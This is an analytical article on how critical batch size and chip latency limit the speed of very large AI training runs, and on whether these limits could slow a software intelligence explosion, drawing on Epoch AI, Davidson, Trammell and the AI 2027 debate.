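In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline, the critical batch size grows as compute^(1/6) from 4 million tokens at the scale of GPT-3, reaching about 27 million tokens for a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Based on the models in the Chinchilla experiments, they assume that the number of layers grows at nearly the same rate. The ratio of batch size to layers, B/L, therefore hardly changes, which is why the simple calculation with fixed values comes close to the full simulation.

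Other assumptions give very different answers. The table shows where efficient three-month training of dense models ends on H100s.

| Assumption | Efficient training ends at (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All latencies cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Fast NVLink connections between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both hardware changes | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batch size follows Zhang and colleagues' law | 3 × 10³⁰ |
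| Batch size follows DeepSeek's law | 3 × 10³³ |

In the baseline, NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips, links only the eight chips in a server. The two hardware changes have a much larger effect together than separately, because if only one bottleneck is removed, the other still limits the run. A tenfold cut in latency may be the most that anything like current technology allows, and since 2017 latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of chip performance.

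The result for Zhang and colleagues' law is better supported than the baseline or the DeepSeek result because it is based on direct measurements of the critical batch size. But a run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP would use about 3 quadrillion tokens, 100,000 times as many as the largest run used to fit the law. Its batches would be about 340 million tokens, compared with 100 million for Khona and colleagues' largest batches.

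With Zhang and colleagues' law and the same trend in layers, the formula above puts the latency wall even further away, at about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. With DeepSeek's law, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put it as high as 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year, so latency will not be the limit on training if batch sizes can grow this fast.

A developer can also train faster by accepting more waste. Under the 2018 theory, going from 20% extra data to 100% extra cuts the number of steps to a third, for about 1.7 times the compute. That would raise the ceiling roughly ninefold, so the definition of the critical batch size matters here too.

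Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their simple formulas could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, because squaring the inputs magnifies any error in them. The efficiency limit depends on the fourth power of one input, the size of the smallest piece of a matrix that keeps a chip busy. The formulas also leave out chip failures, which makes the estimates somewhat optimistic. The figure of 2 × 10²⁸ is best read as somewhere between 10²⁷ and 10³⁰.

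### Power and chips probably run out first

In a separate report, Epoch AI compared the latency wall with other constraints on training runs in 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a US network of data centres | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
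| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Power was the tightest constraint, followed by chips, and latency was the least restrictive. But a run that size is ten times the baseline limit for efficient training on H100s, so it would need faster links or faster growth in batch size, or developers would have to accept idle chips.

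The report's latency range includes Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's 2 × 10³¹, but this is weak confirmation because the report used their measurement of chip latency and its other assumptions differ from theirs in ways that partly cancel. It allowed runs of up to nine months and started from batches of 60 million tokens, a rumoured figure for GPT-4. It also assumed deeper models and much slower communication, with at least 290 microseconds per layer in each step, compared with 36 in the calculation above.

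### The three-year forecast in late 2026

In late 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training to reach the efficiency limit in about three years. Epoch AI's account started from the largest model then known, trained with about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and assumed that training compute would grow four to five times a year. At that rate, the 400-fold increase to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take about four years, so training would reach the limit closer to 2028 than 2027.

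No known training run has come close to the limit yet. A summary by Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known. The New York Times has since put GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ calculations, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: AI Loops 101*, which is about a twentieth of the limit. At the growth rate of five times a year given in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest runs would reach the limit in late 2028.

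The supply of chips suggests a similar date. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, a utilisation rate implied by the published figures for Llama 3.1, it could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, one site could reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP per three months in early 2028.

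Developers may not need to go that far so soon. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, first author of the 2018 theory and a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The largest Claude models may have used more.

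By the time runs reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the H100 baseline will be out of date. NVIDIA now sells systems that connect 72 chips by NVLink instead of eight. Connecting every chip this way raised the limit twentyfold in the simulation, so groups of 72 should provide part of that gain. But the newer chips also compute faster, which can cancel the benefit of better links, as it did with the H100.

Some developers may also train without combining gradients across all chips at every step. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, several groups of chips each train their own copy of the model for dozens or hundreds of steps before combining the changes. Slow links between distant data centres then matter much less, which makes it easier to draw power from several sites.

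DiLoCo helps less with the latency wall, because every step within each group still has to pass through all the layers in order. It moves the wall only if the groups together can usefully process more tokens per step than an ordinary run could. Google researchers who fitted scaling laws to DiLoCo in 2025 found that it worked best with larger batches than ordinary data parallelism did, but their models were thousands of times smaller than those near the wall.

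## Could the limit slow an AI takeoff?

When OpenAI announced the 2018 theory, it expected the critical batch size to become less of an obstacle over time. Harder tasks tend to have noisier gradients, so OpenAI thought larger batches would probably become useful, "removing one potential limit to further growth of AI systems". The best batch size rose more than 10,000-fold from the Atari game Pong to five-a-side Dota 2. OpenAI also expected faster training to speed up research by letting researchers try out ideas more often, and it took the results as a sign that AI capabilities might improve rapidly within a few years.

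OpenAI had in mind only that large training runs would have to become possible. For a fast takeoff, they would also have to finish quickly.

### Why training time matters

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In the fastest scenarios, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, which makes them better at finding further improvements. This is called a software intelligence explosion.

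If each round of improvement needs a newly trained model, no round can be shorter than a training run. So training runs must keep getting shorter for progress to keep accelerating. A shorter run needs either fewer steps, which the critical batch size limits, or faster steps, which latency limits.

Shortening a training run sharply reduces how much compute it can use. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found a baseline limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a three-month run on H100s. This limit is proportional to the square of the time allowed, so it drops to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a one-month run and about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a ten-day run, half the compute used to train Grok 4.

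*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines the generation time as the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once. Many simple models of an intelligence explosion predict that capabilities would reach infinity at a finite date. Nobody takes the infinity literally, but Ord shows that even approximating this growth requires the generation time to fall rapidly towards zero. Once it stops falling, faster-than-exponential growth would probably end. Progress could still be very fast, since each generation could be much better than the last.

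Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list long training runs among four frictions that could hold back an explosion. The authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Using estimates of how much progress past research effort has produced, they calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. A three-month training run would then span two and a half years of progress at today's pace. They write that there is no direct evidence on how much training time would slow progress.

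### How much delay would retraining cause?

Tom Davidson estimated the delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presented as a rough research note. He measured progress in software doublings, each of which halves the compute needed to train an equally capable model. His central estimate, ignoring retraining, was that the pace of progress doubles after about five software doublings, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

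To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time, which they can do by using one software doubling to reduce the compute for the run rather than to make the model smarter. Retraining therefore raises the number of doublings needed from five to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme scenario where the pace would otherwise double after every software doubling, retraining raises the number from one to two, a much larger proportional increase.

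Davidson also built spreadsheet models, which gave longer delays. They start just after a company has trained an AI that can do all AI research. At that point, algorithms are doubling in efficiency about every month, roughly ten times faster than in early 2025. The company then uses half of its compute to find better algorithms and half for further training. The table shows how many months pass before capabilities become infinite in the model.

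| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 100 days | First run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the spreadsheets, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run took 100 days, and about twice as long if it took 30. These delays are larger than in the theoretical model because automation is assumed to arrive before training runs get any shorter. If research speeds up gradually, developers will have time to shorten their runs along the way, so the theoretical model is the better guide.

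Davidson writes that half the compute means half the training time "assuming we can parallelise training sufficiently". The critical batch size, which he does not mention, could make that assumption false. If developers can't parallelise training enough, he writes, retraining could slow an explosion much more. The spreadsheets partly avoid the problem because the company in them keeps training the same model instead of restarting from scratch.

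### Can a run of 10²⁹ FLOP finish in 100 days?

The first run in Davidson's spreadsheets uses 10²⁹ FLOP and takes 100 days. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas allow a rough check of whether that is possible. The calculations in this section and the next combine the two works and appear in neither.

Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of this size trains a model with 29 trillion parameters on about 580 trillion tokens. With batches of 4 million tokens, that takes 144 million steps. A model with 100 layers needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per step, because each layer requires four matrix multiplications that take 9 microseconds each. Latency alone therefore sets a minimum of about 6 days, well below 100 days.

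Keeping the chips busy is harder, because the run is five times larger than the limit for efficient three-month training on H100s. The minimum time for efficient training grows with the square root of the run's size, so this run would take at least about 200 days. The simulated limits for other models and hardware give shorter times.

| Model and hardware | Shortest efficient run of 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|
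| Dense model, H100s | 200 days |
| Mixture-of-experts model, H100s | 110 days |
| Dense model, all latencies cut to a tenth | 90 days |
| Dense model, NVLink between all chips | 45 days |
| Dense model, both hardware changes | 4 days |

Larger batches would also shorten training. At a given model depth, doubling the batch size halves both the 6-day minimum and the 200-day figure. The baseline batch for this run would be about 35 million tokens. Under the law that Zhang, Morwani and colleagues measured, it would be about 150 million, and the shortest efficient run would take roughly 25 to 45 days, depending on which simulated limit is the starting point.

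A company could also finish the dense run in 100 days on ordinary H100s by accepting lower utilisation. It would need about 2.5 to 2.8 times as many chips as for the 200-day run and would use 25% to 40% more chip time. Davidson's 100 days is therefore plausible as far as parallelism goes, but getting the chips is a bigger problem. At 40% utilisation, the run would need about 29 million H100s, with 19 times the computing power of Colossus 2.

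Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's run sizes are uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude, so these training times could be off by a factor of three to ten. The 6-day minimum could be less than a day or as much as two months.

### What if runs have to become much shorter?

In a software intelligence explosion the number of chips is fixed, so developers shorten a training run by finding algorithms that need less compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, halving the compute makes the model and the dataset each about 30% smaller. If the ratio of batch size to layers stays the same, the minimum training time set by latency falls by about 30% too, which is less than the 50% cut in compute. The limit on parallelism therefore becomes tighter as runs get shorter.

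At the latency wall, halving the training time would take two software doublings instead of one, and Davidson's six doublings would become seven. If batch size follows Zhang and colleagues' law, smaller datasets also require smaller batches, and the total would rise to about seven and a half.

For most of the explosion, training time would be some way above the latency minimum. A run that starts at 100 days, with a latency minimum of 6 days, reaches the minimum only after about eight halvings, because the minimum falls too. By then the run takes around nine hours. Before that point, utilisation falls slowly as the runs shrink, and halving the training time takes about 1.2 doublings. Davidson's figure of six then becomes 6.2.

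On these assumptions, the critical batch size would slow a typical software intelligence explosion only slightly. It would matter more in the extreme scenario, where the pace of progress doubles after one software doubling without retraining and after two with it. At the latency wall, the pace with retraining would double only after three or three and a half software doublings. The weak assumption is that today's batch-size laws would still hold after AI researchers had changed the training algorithms many times. A method that learned as much from a tenth of the data could have a quite different critical batch size.

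### Can research itself run in parallel?

Other parts of research besides training also have to happen in order. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that standard growth models neglect this problem. They assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

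In AI research, experiments and training runs contain computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but each still takes as long. Researchers also have to coordinate. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work and can combine their results. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever raises these ceilings, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. He describes three cases:

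- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, an explosion happens as the standard models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

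The critical batch size is one of the few parts of this problem that researchers have measured, though Trammell does not name it. By his definition, a training algorithm that tolerates larger batches is parallelization technology. His cases depend on how fast the methods improve, but the measurements show how the limit grows with data when the method stays the same, so we can't tell from them which case is right.

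Coordination may be easier for AI researchers than for people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, but not unlimited parallelism. He suggests looking for the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. He claims that forecasts need to include these constraints, but not that the constraints will delay an explosion.

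### Amdahl's law and AI 2027

A similar dispute followed *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. *AI 2027* estimated that superhuman AI researchers would speed up AI research 25-fold and that superintelligent ones would speed it up 250-fold. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a 2025 forum post, the user snewman objected that such figures require almost every part of the work to become faster. Amdahl's law states that the part of a process that can't be accelerated limits the speed-up of the whole. If 1% of the work continues at its old speed, the total speed-up can't exceed 100-fold. snewman thought the forecast had neglected activities such as collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs.

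Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scenario defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that can do the whole job at least as well as the best human, and much faster. No human task would then slow the work, so the objection has to depend on a shortage of compute. He thought that choosing experiments better might make the same compute more than 100 times as useful. One of the scenario's authors said that their analysis already allowed for bottlenecks, and snewman agreed that the objection came mostly from misunderstanding the milestones.

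Greenblatt's reply works for tasks that people do, but a researcher who thinks 30 times faster doesn't speed up gradient steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph apply Amdahl's law to these steps. In Davidson's account, leading models take about three months to train and come out one to two years apart. If all other work became instant and training still took three months, new models could appear only four to eight times as often. With 6-day runs, they could appear 60 to 120 times as often.

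Both figures are below the 250-fold speed-up in AI 2027, though that speed-up measures something different. The scenario's multipliers describe how fast research advances, and one new model can include the results of many advances. A long training run limits how often the AIs doing the research improve, but they can keep working during the run.

### Progress without long training runs

Some improvements don't require a new model. Davidson lists better prompting, better tool use, more efficient ways of running a model, and perhaps fine-tuning. His estimates of the delay exclude these, and he thinks they could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch.

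Reducing the compute needed to run a model is especially important because it lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these efficiency gains to population growth. In its model, the number of automated researchers stays fixed without them, and a fixed number can't sustain exponential growth. Developers can apply some gains to an existing model, for example by storing its parameters at lower precision. Other gains, such as those from a more efficient architecture, require a new model.

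Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could also improve the same model repeatedly through post-training, the training that follows the main run, but say it is unclear how far this can go. Post-training also has delays, because in reinforcement learning a language model usually writes each attempt one token at a time. A long attempt therefore takes a while even with unlimited chips.

AI researchers might also raise the critical batch size. Muon and SOAP already seem to tolerate larger batches than Adam. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, could raise the limit greatly if they became practical for large models. So far, calculating the full curvature has required too much computation, and estimates of it can make training unstable. Wider models with fewer layers would also shorten each step, but there is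 little research on how much performance they would lose.

Automated researchers could try such ideas quickly on small models, but according to Chan and colleagues, small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales. Better methods of extrapolation could change that. Until they do, a company might have to complete a long training run to test whether a new method can shorten training.
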